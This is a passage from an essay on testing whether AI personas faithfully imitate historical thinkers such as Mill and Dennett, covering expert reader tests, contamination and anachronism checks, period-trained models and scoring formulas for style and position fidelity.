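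In some ways, Mill is harder to imitate convincingly than the reviewers in the main experiment. They were unusually consistent, whereas he wrote in many genres over half a century. A verifier also has far more of his writing to learn from, which makes a superficial imitation easier to catch. The French experiment suggests that an author's fame alone isn't enough for a model to match his style, at least for models from 2024. Those models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text by and about Proust, yet didn't match his use of function words.

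A current model is likely to get a higher raw style score for Mill than for an unknown reviewer, but that score is weaker evidence that the model has learned to write like him. Gupta and Ishihara knew which three reviews Gemini could copy from, but a model impersonating Mill can draw on anything by him in its training data, not just the passages in the prompt.

Testers therefore have to search the whole corpus for copied text, not just the samples. They should also include near matches, since the model's training data may contain a different edition. If removing the copied sentences lowers the persona's score to the level of Mill's contemporaries, the model was quoting Mill and had not learned to write like him.

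## Whether expert readers can tell the model from the thinker

One way to test a persona is to mix its answers with the thinker's own and ask people who know the thinker's work to pick out the genuine ones. Unlike software that counts words, these readers can follow an argument. A Mill scholar, for example, might notice that a generated letter blurs one of Mill's distinctions even if it uses function words exactly as he did.

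The best-known test of this kind, from 2022, used Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and religion. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer model and a named philosopher. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on it in its section on philosophy.

### The Dennett experiment

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Dennett gave the researchers his digital corpus, and in March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of it. The model made four passes through the training text, about three million tokens from 15 books and 269 articles. The text included published interviews, which suited the task because the prompt presented each question as an interviewer's and ended with Dennett's name, so that the model would continue with his reply.

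The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. Dennett answered them first, in 40 to 122 words each, and the researchers then collected four answers per question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. They cut the model's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

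Readers saw the five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. They then rated each answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). Dennett or Anna Strasser, one of the researchers, nominated each expert. A second group came from Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog. Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so they tried to pick the answer by an "actual human philosopher" and rated how much each answer sounded like one.

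| Readers | Number | Correct guesses | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, and the ordinary participants' score was not significantly different from that. The researchers had predicted at least 80 percent for the experts. According to Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), no expert got all ten right and only one got nine. The blog readers did about as well as the experts, although only 18 percent had read more than 1,000 pages of Dennett, compared with 68 percent of the experts. Most of the blog readers had graduate degrees in philosophy, which may have helped them as much as knowing Dennett's books helped the experts.

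Some people who heard these results suspected that the model was reciting Dennett's own writing, which would mean the experts were only "mistaking Dennett for Dennett" (*GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*, 2022). The researchers ran the answers through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, which found 5 percent overall similarity to other texts and no match with the fine-tuning data. They also searched for identical strings of six or more words and found 21 in the model's 3,240 words. Most were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of", and the longest, at 11 words, was mostly a book title.

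The model used Dennett's habitual phrases more often than he did. Its answers contained 124 different five-word strings from the corpus, or 38 per 1,000 words, while Dennett's contained 18 in 745 words, or 24 per 1,000. The researchers suggest that the model might in some respects be a "supernormal" Dennett.

### Easy and hard questions

The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 percent correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames, and some readers noticed. Without these two questions, the experts' score falls from 51 to 44 percent. The clue had nothing to do with philosophy, so readers could have identified the model even if it had Dennett's opinion of Chalmers exactly right. The experts' scores of 72 percent on the nature of the self and 64 percent on animal suffering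 are better evidence that they recognized Dennett's thinking, because readers said afterwards that style and content had guided them on those questions.

The hardest question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess machine's beliefs are only a convenient fiction. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose a model-generated answer that said some robots already had beliefs and desires, and cited Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Eight chose another model-generated answer, which exceeded the length limit because of a counting error.

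The experts had good reason to doubt the genuine answer. Dennett was famous for the "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. In the 1970s and 1980s he argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well has beliefs, including chess machines. He also liked to mention Brooks's robots.

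On free will, eight experts chose Dennett's answer and eleven chose one of the model's. The model had written that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, someone who thinks free will is possible even if physical forces determine everything we do, and the model's remark is standard for that view. Dennett had answered that anyone who asks for reasons and weighs them has free will, and joked that "we'd have to institutionalize" a person who lost that freedom. Among readers who commented on *Results*, one took the joke for a machine drifting off topic, while another recognized Dennett's humour in it.

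Experts easily rejected the model's worst answers. They never chose nine of its 40 answers, and they gave two of those nine an average rating of only 1.20. One called consciousness one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces", and the other said that chimpanzees very probably can't suffer. But ordinary participants gave the answer about consciousness an average of 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. A student who consults a persona instead of reading the philosopher is in the same position as those participants. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett said that most of the answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense, and he would endorse a few of the best as they stood.

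### Fidelity and novelty

Schwitzgebel returned to the robot question in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), which uses his team's name for the model. He argues that DigiDan's answer may have been truer to Dennett's corpus than Dennett's own reply. Dennett grew more sceptical about AI late in life and warned against "counterfeit people", but those writings are a small part of his work, and the model had learned mainly from the rest.

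Schwitzgebel connects the case to an argument by his student Bhavya Sharma, who built a digital replica of him. Sharma holds that replicas trade off fidelity to the corpus against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, which would be useless to someone who wants the thinker's view on a new question. A replica with too much novelty gives random or generic answers. Sharma compares a replica to a restaurant recommender, which should suggest places the user hasn't tried but would probably like. The user could set it to be more or less adventurous. Schwitzgebel sees a replica as a snapshot or an average of a person who keeps changing.

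Aaron Zimmerman replied that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible and added that a model able to build its own tools for thinking might have reached Dennett's later conclusion. If Zimmerman is right, the model's answer matched most of the corpus but was out of date as an imitation of Dennett in 2022. One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed giving recent writings more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed but warned that relying too heavily on a small set of texts could make a model unstable.

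Dennett may not have changed his mind about chess machines. In July 2022 he told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still held that chess computers are very limited agents to which the intentional stance attributes beliefs. His original answer may have been a joke that left out half his view. If so, the experts who rejected it understood what Dennett believed, and their only mistake was thinking he hadn't written it.

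Either way, the case shows that the test favours typical answers, because an expert who doesn't know which answer is genuine has to pick the one most like the rest of the thinker's work. Real people are sometimes terse, flippant or careless, or have had a new idea. A model trained to produce probable text will often stay closer to the average, so its answer can look more authentic than the real one. On eight of the ten questions in 2022, however, more experts chose Dennett's answer than any one of the model's.

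Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked non-experts whether poems were by a famous poet or by an AI imitating that poet. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly below chance, because they judged the imitations to be human more often than the real poems. Porter and Machery think readers liked the simplicity of the imitations and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. Judging by the title of the critical reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Davis has a much lower opinion of the same imitations.

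### Does fooling experts make an imitation faithful?

A test with expert readers can show that a persona is faithful only if the experts really can't tell its answers from the thinker's, see enough text to judge, and would notice any difference that matters. The Dennett experiment gives reasons to doubt all three conditions.

The experts could distinguish Dennett's answers from the model's to a considerable extent. They chose Dennett's answer 50.8 percent of the time and each of the four model answers 12.3 percent of the time on average. If their relative preferences stayed the same when they compared Dennett's answer with just one of the model's, they would be right about 0.508 / (0.508 + 0.123) = 80 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because it averages over easy and hard questions, but it shows how much the score depends on the number of alternatives. The score also depends on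 their quality. One reader of *Results* suggested that experts would do barely better than chance if someone had first picked out the model's best answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that the score would fall, but doubted that it would fall so far.

The model looks worse in the experts' ratings than in their guesses. The forced choice records only which answer an expert picked, not how sure they were, and one good imitation among the four is enough to cause a wrong guess. The average rating of 2.34 also covers the bad imitations, which matters because users normally get one answer, not the best of four. But the experts rated the answers immediately after guessing, and may have rated the one they picked more generously. That would widen the gap between the thinker's ratings and the model's for experts who guessed correctly, and narrow it for the rest.

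The answers were also very short, with the model's longest at 146 words, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. The researchers stress that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions the machine at length, and they assume that Dennett experts would have identified the model in one. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* lists length among the things that affect how well people recognize machine text. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts read research proposals much longer than Dennett's answers and correctly identified 79 percent of the AI-written ones and 72 percent of the human ones. The models weren't imitating anyone in particular, however, so length is only one possible reason for the higher scores.

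Experts in a subject may still fail to recognize machine writing about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes studies in which coaches, surgeons and psychologists could not reliably tell AI-written texts in their own fields from human ones. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five experienced users was right about all 60 articles in a set, even though the AI-written half had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing. Dennett's experts took the test months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of them can have had such practice. Today's philosophers might do better just because they have used chatbots more. However, recognizing a persona by its chatbot style reveals little about whether it represents the thinker's views accurately.

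The weakest assumption is that readers would notice any important difference. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions while impersonating people who had appeared on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. This may be partly because the real guests were speaking live and had no time to polish their sentences.

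Readers' judgments weren't entirely random, since a real answer's authenticity rating fell by 0.46 standard deviations when Herbold and colleagues attributed it to the wrong speaker. But readers judged about half of the imitations to be different in content from what the person had said, and only about a third to be similar. Similarity of content had a weak negative correlation with authenticity (−0.16). How authentic an imitation sounded was therefore no guide to whether it matched the speaker's own answer, though an imitation with different content may still express something the speaker believes.

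The Dennett researchers treat indistinguishability as an indirect measure of quality, and they warn that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, concludes more narrowly from the results that people can no longer identify machine-written text beyond doubt. The evidence supports that claim much better than the claim that the model is faithful to Dennett.

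### Readers and fine-tuned imitations

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), the largest later study of individual authors' styles, compared language models with human imitators. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 samples of each author's work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete books.

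Readers then chose between a human and an AI imitation without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. When judging style, they also saw the author's original excerpt, so they didn't need to know the author already.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. For the expert readers and the fine-tuned model, the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt for style were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human's. That sounds like eight wins for every loss, but in a two-way choice each win for one side is a loss for the other. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI won, then

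OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won 74 percent of the time, or nearly three wins for every loss. The table converts all the results this way.

| Readers | Style: prompted AI won | Style: fine-tuned AI won | Quality: prompted AI won | Quality: fine-tuned AI won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
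| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned model won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, and the size of an author's corpus made almost no difference. The researchers checked for verbatim copying and found none.

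These results are the best evidence so far that a fine-tuned model can please readers who judge style closely. The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well about style, while the general readers hardly agreed at all on the prompted excerpts, so a preference among general readers is weaker evidence about the author's voice. But the model was compared with other imitators, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask readers to tell the imitations from genuine excerpts. The results therefore don't show that readers would mistake an imitation of Rushdie for his own writing. The researchers also specified the content of each excerpt in advance, so the model never had to work out what the author would say, as a model impersonating a philosopher must.

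Repeating the Dennett experiment with a far better model than GPT-3 could raise or lower the score. A prompted model's habits might give it away, as they did in this study's excerpts. A fine-tuned model might write answers that experts prefer to the philosopher's. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) had philosophers rate anonymous answers by an AI and by human experts. In 2023 the AI averaged 2.85 and the humans 3.45, but the AI later scored higher than the humans on coherence (4.7 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). An expert who assumes that the best answer is the philosopher's would now often be wrong.

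### A reader test for Mill

Mill cannot answer new questions, so a reader test has to use letters he really wrote. A Mill scholar may remember the genuine letter from the *Collected Works*, which is a human form of contamination. The tester should ask readers which letters they recognize and exclude their judgements of those letters. Mill also cannot comment on the answers afterwards, as Dennett did and as Peter Singer did for a chatbot of himself in Häyry's *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025).

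The experiments suggest several improvements on a five-way guess. Readers could rate the letters one at a time, on separate scales for style, position and reasoning, before guessing who wrote any of them. They could also give their reasons, so that the tester can discount clues like "Dave" and "Jerry". As in a test with a verifier, the set should include letters by Mill's contemporaries and, if possible, imitations by a skilled human writer.

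## Whether the model keeps to what the thinker could have known

A persona can match Mill's style, convince people who know his work, and still mention something he couldn't have known. Period fidelity therefore needs a separate test that covers facts, vocabulary and assumptions from after the thinker's time.

Later facts are the easiest to catch. Mill died in May 1873, so a Mill persona that mentions Alexander Graham Bell's telephone, patented in 1876, has made an error that can be checked in any encyclopedia. Later vocabulary takes more care to judge. A persona that describes itself as a "rule utilitarian" is using a term from the 1950s. One that defends its "harm principle" is using later commentators' name for Mill's own idea, which he called "one very simple principle".

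Assumptions from after the thinker's time are hard to detect because there is no word or date to look up. For example, a Mill persona might argue for wider suffrage and assume that every vote should count the same. Mill disagreed, and proposed extra votes for the better educated in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, but a modern reader probably shares the persona's assumption and so won't notice it. A tester also can't mark down everything that sounds modern, because Mill asked Parliament in 1867 to give women the vote. Luo and colleagues, who trained a model on text up to 1913, list later social values among the leaks that their own tests could miss, since finding them requires drawing out particular answers and judging each one.

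### Prompting and fine-tuning a modern model

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared three ways of producing period prose. They first trained a date classifier, a program that estimates when a passage was published, on American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of each book, and asked it to continue each passage in the same style for at least 200 words.

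The classifier's estimates for the genuine passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q·log(Q / M)

P and Q are the two distributions of estimated dates, and M is their average. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical. It was 0.310 with one period passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so adding passages didn't help.

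Fine-tuning worked far better by this measure. After training on about 2,000 passages and their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o mini had a divergence of 0.002. GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, had a divergence of 0.006, though its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

Human judges were harder to satisfy. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers then often blamed on a fungus. Another was a 1913 description of a richly coloured sunrise on the moon. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on four-fifths of the question-passage pairs, and had it answer the remaining questions. They repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had answers to all 250 questions.

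Three experts first judged whether individual answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They agreed 79 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, and they often had to do research before deciding. Other experts then tried to tell the genuine passage from three generated answers.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible | Picked as the genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
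| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Books of 1905–14 | not rated | 56% |

Experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage slightly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but they chose the genuine passage nearly twice as often as the model's. If they had only those two passages to choose from and their relative preferences held, they would be right about 65 percent of the time. The same calculation gave 80 percent for the Dennett experts.

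The classifier and the experts therefore disagreed about fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because they judged separately trained versions of the model, and the experts' version was trained on only about 200 passages. But Underwood and colleagues point out that the classifier had learned only to estimate dates, probably from coarse features of style. It could easily date an answer to 1910 even if the answer gave the modern explanation of beriberi. The human tests didn't include GPT-1914, so the team's tentative conclusion that reliable simulation may require training on period prose rests mainly on the shortcomings of the other two methods.

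Experts make mistakes about vocabulary too. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, showed two English scholars ten genuine Victorian paragraphs and ten by a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. The scholars got nine of their 20 judgements on the genuine paragraphs wrong. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s, although the phrase was in use in the nineteenth century. Two readers are too few to establish an error rate, but a tester should look words up instead of relying on an expert's judgement.

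*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. It adds a second classifier, trained to separate genuine period text from machine-written text, and compares each answer's scores with those of genuine passages of similar date and length. Someone testing a Mill persona could make the same comparison with Mill's letters. If the dating classifier usually dates the real letters ten years too early, it should date a good persona's letters ten years too early as well.

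### Telling a model to forget

A prompted knowledge cutoff tells a model to answer as if it knew of nothing after a given date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o and two open models. With a basic instruction, the models kept to the cutoff on 65 to 81 percent of factual questions and 67 to 69 percent of questions about words that have changed meaning. They kept to it on only 39 to 62 percent of questions that didn't mention an event after the cutoff but whose answers depended on it.

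Questions of this last kind matter most when the model impersonates a philosopher. Few users will ask Mill about the telephone, but many will ask whether socialism could work, and the later history of socialism can shape the answer without being mentioned. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made this problem worse, lowering its success rate from 50.5 to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore.

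A different prompt had the model state its cutoff in a sentence, briefly recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years, and then answer. This raised GPT-4o's rate on the indirect questions to 66.4 percent. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The basic instruction worked 72 percent of the time and the longer one 89.5 percent. However, a fair test also needs events from before the cutoff, because the correct answer under a cutoff was always "no" and a model that denied everything would have scored 100 percent.

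These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can completely remove hindsight, because the model still contains the later knowledge. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't un-know the war that followed.

### Models trained only on old text

The alternative is to keep later text out of the training data. The table lists four models built this way. Its last two columns come from History-Event, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues made from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They described each event to the model and asked what the event was and when it took place. An answer counted if it contained correct information beyond the description, even if the year was wrong.

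| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, by version | not tested | not tested |

Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can usually retain more information. TimeCapsule leaked nothing from after 1875, but this is weak evidence that it keeps to its period, because it also recalled almost nothing from before 1875. Talkie leaked most often, but it had also retained far more information that could leak.

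History-Event also measures how improbable a model finds the description of an event:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A higher figure means the model predicted the text less well. For the models trained on old text, the figure began to rise shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while an ordinary modern model showed no such rise. This confirms that the cutoff had an effect, but it can't establish that the training data was free of later text.

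Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, shows why. Liu trained a model on Chinese books written before 1840. Relative to a modern model, descriptions of later events were 38 percent harder for it to predict than descriptions of events up to 1820. But the difficulty rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles in the training data stopped at 1820. A separate search of the corpus found material written after the cutoff, including at least four whole books, that none of the tests on the model had revealed.

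### How later text gets in

Most leaks come from misdated texts. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began before 1913 can add volumes published decades later to the training data. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this problem. Old books can also contain introductions and footnotes added later. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter Talkie's training text for anachronistic phrases, but the model still learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also found that modern text-recognition models sometimes insert modern facts when transcribing scans of old pages.

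Liu's first attempt failed more badly because the software dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. In an online exchange about the same danger (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), the Ranke-4B developer described a cautious rule of discarding texts with doubtful dates and using the latest date where several are possible.

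Searching for suspicious words helps only if the word list is sound. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a Polish corpus ending in 1918 and had to remove many terms from the list after reading them in context. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and a genuine 1908 text mentioned 1968 as the year a loan would be paid off. Liu adds the precaution of checking the cleaned corpus with words that the cleaning software didn't use, because reusing the same words would only confirm that the software ran.

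Modern influence can return when developers train the model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to produce the ones Claude preferred. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to the period.

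TypewriterLM's developers avoided this by restricting its sample answers to words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them for later knowledge. The word restriction keeps out later vocabulary, though old words can still express a modern assumption. It may also reduce how much the model recalls. TypewriterLM recalled far less than Talkie, but Talkie is also larger and had nearly five times as much text.

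### What a period model represents

*Chronologic* directly tests what training on old text achieves by comparing the 1930 version of Talkie, which was trained on such text, with a version trained on web pages. Underwood and colleagues measured which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability. The 1930 version chose correctly on 39.5 percent of fill-in-the-gap questions and the web version on 18.2 percent. On questions that required an answer from a particular social perspective, the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 percent. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained on old text, and no model was fully persuasive.

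People may still take such a model as a guide to the past. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted the model's moral verdicts, for example on a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her. Before and after, they rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

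The experiment measured a change in living people's beliefs, and Yakura and colleagues warn that it doesn't show what people in 1930 thought. Talkie also differs from GPT-5.5 in style and ability, so the cutoff alone may not explain the effect. Yakura and colleagues add that a cutoff must hold for the whole system, including any database it searches. A Mill persona that searches the Toronto edition could retrieve its editors' twentieth-century introductions even if the model's training data ended in 1873.

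*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that historical language models represent surviving archives, shaped by literacy, genre and preservation, and don't simulate past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations, which each need different evidence. A claim about Mill is a fourth kind, because he spent much of his career disagreeing with what his contemporaries published. In TimeCapsule's training data, 37 percent of the documents are parliamentary or legal and less than 1 percent are philosophy. A model that accurately reflected such an archive would probably oppose votes for women, which Mill supported.

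### Fine-tuning a period model on Mill

Fine-tuning a period model on one thinker's works is the obvious next step, but nobody appears to have published an attempt. One thinker's works probably contain enough text, since TypewriterLM learned to follow instructions from about 1,000 examples. One version's training data included exchanges from parliamentary debates of 1853–64, with the original speeches as the answers. A developer could use Mill's replies to strangers as answers in the same way, and would then need to supply only the questions.

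Choosing a model is harder because TimeCapsule, whose cutoff suits Mill best, only continues text and can barely reproduce facts about an event. TypewriterLM and Talkie are more capable, but their training text runs 40 and 57 years past his death. Their answers could therefore describe Mill as later commentators saw him, or reflect the outcomes of events he only predicted.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model Mill's phrasing more readily than his outlook. *Chronologic* includes a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score from 8.6 to 36.2 percent on fill-in-the-gap questions, but only from 9.5 to 14.9 percent on questions that required a particular perspective. A period model fine-tuned on Mill might likewise write in his manner but fall back on ordinary Victorian opinion wherever his works gave no direct answer.

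One of the benchmark's questions is how important Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the viewpoint of the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu. The correct answer, from Basu's 1922 book, credits Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers is also period prose, but comes from a British government report of 1882. A tester could check a model in the same way by setting passages by Mill against passages by his opponents.

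### A short test for a Mill persona

This test uses pairs of items on related subjects, one from before Mill's death and one from after it.

| Subject | Mill could have known | Mill could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | The Ballot Act, 1872 | The result of the first general election by secret ballot, 1874 |
| Married women's property | The Act of 1870 | The Act of 1882 |
| Communication | The Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Bell's telephone, 1876 |
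| Heredity | "Natural selection", in Darwin's book of 1859 | "Eugenics", coined in 1883 |
| His own work | *The Subjection of Women*, 1869 | Reviews of his *Three Essays on Religion*, 1874 |
| Ethics | "Utilitarian" | "Rule utilitarian", 1950s |

The tester asks about each item in a separate conversation and calculates

P = K − L

where K is the share of earlier items the persona knows about, and L is the share of later items it shows knowledge of. A persona that claims ignorance of everything scores 0, and so does one that knows everything. By this measure, the History-Event results give Talkie 0.52, TypewriterLM 0.20 and TimeCapsule 0.005. Six pairs are enough for a first check but not for a firm result. Even if a persona showed no knowledge of 60 later items, its true leakage rate could still be about 5 percent.

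If a prompt mentions something from after the thinker's time, the impersonated thinker should ask what it means. "I am not familiar with the telephone as of 1873" should count as a leak, since nobody describes his own present that way. Underwood and colleagues found such disclaimers in up to a fifth of some models' answers. A model can also fail by inventing a meaning. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsule with the word "computer", it produced a description of a diseased lung. They interpret this as Victorian reasoning by way of medical statistics, but a small model may simply have produced unrelated medical text. "Computer" is also a poor test word, because in Mill's day it meant a person who did calculations.

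Direct questions won't reveal hindsight that influences an answer without being stated in it. The tester should also ask for predictions, such as whether secret voting will end bribery at elections or whether Prussia's victory over France in 1871 will bring a lasting peace. A single accurate prediction doesn't show hindsight, but a persona that repeatedly predicts what happened, with more confidence than Mill showed in his own predictions, is probably using later knowledge.

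To find assumptions that postdate Mill, two readers who know his works can list what each reply takes for granted and look for passages in the corpus that support or contradict it. Where Mill left no evidence either way, they should record the assumption as undecided, because their own sense of what a Victorian would have believed isn't a reliable guide to what Mill believed.

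## Whether the model takes the positions the thinker would have taken

Even if a persona has all of Mill's small habits of wording, that doesn't show it has learned anything about how he thought, because Burrows's Delta, which measures the match in style, was chosen because it ignores content. For example, adding a single "not" to a letter in favour of banning alcohol would turn it against the ban, which was Mill's position, but would hardly change its Delta.

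Some systems separate voice from argument by design. In the *AI Founding Fathers* pipeline, one component works out the argument, and a final one rewrites it in the founder's voice, with instructions not to add new ideas. That last step could make an argument Hamilton rejected sound as much like him as one he accepted. Style can give some evidence of how a persona argues, since a writer's use of "but" may reflect a habit of conceding points to opponents, but it doesn't show which side the persona takes.

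### Scoring answers against the record

Position fidelity needs its own test, with questions that the thinker is known to have answered:

1. Two scholars independently list Mill's positions, with a date, a passage and his main reason for each. They drop any position they can't agree on.
2. The tester turns each position into a neutral question, and removes every passage that answers it from the material for building the persona.
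3. The persona answers each question in a new conversation with a user who expresses no opinion. The tester repeats the question in other words to check that the answer is stable.
4. Judges who don't know which system wrote an answer compare it with the recorded position, and mark its reasoning separately.

The basic score is the agreement rate:

A = answers that match the recorded position / questions asked

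The second step doesn't prevent contamination if the model has already trained on the passage.

The scoring key needs more than "for" and "against". In *On Liberty*, Mill sets out both sides of whether the law should punish people who keep gambling houses and declines to decide, so a persona that takes a firm view either way misrepresents him. He opposes a general ban on alcohol but would allow a special restriction on someone who has committed violence while drunk. A persona that rejects every restriction matches his general position but misses this exception.

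### Subtracting the model's own opinions

A high agreement rate may say little about the persona, because Mill and a modern chatbot agree on a good deal. He wanted votes for women, and an assistant with no persona at all would presumably say the same. The tester should therefore put the same questions to the same model without the persona. Assistants often decline to take sides, so the prompt has to ask which position is better supported. The score is then

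F = (A_persona − A_default) / (1 − A_default)

where A_default is the agreement rate without the persona. A score of 1 means that the persona always takes Mill's position, and 0 means that it does so no more often than the unprompted model. Here are invented results for 60 questions:

| | Default answer matches Mill | Default answer doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Persona matches Mill | 33 | 12 |
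| Persona doesn't match | 3 | 12 |

The persona agrees with Mill on 45 questions (75 percent) and the default on 36 (60 percent), so F is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. The persona changed 12 answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If the persona made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so 60 questions are barely enough to detect an effect of this size.

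In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind on fictional characters. They stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did when given only the character's name, location and factual memories, without the personality and goals. A judge model coded every action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception.

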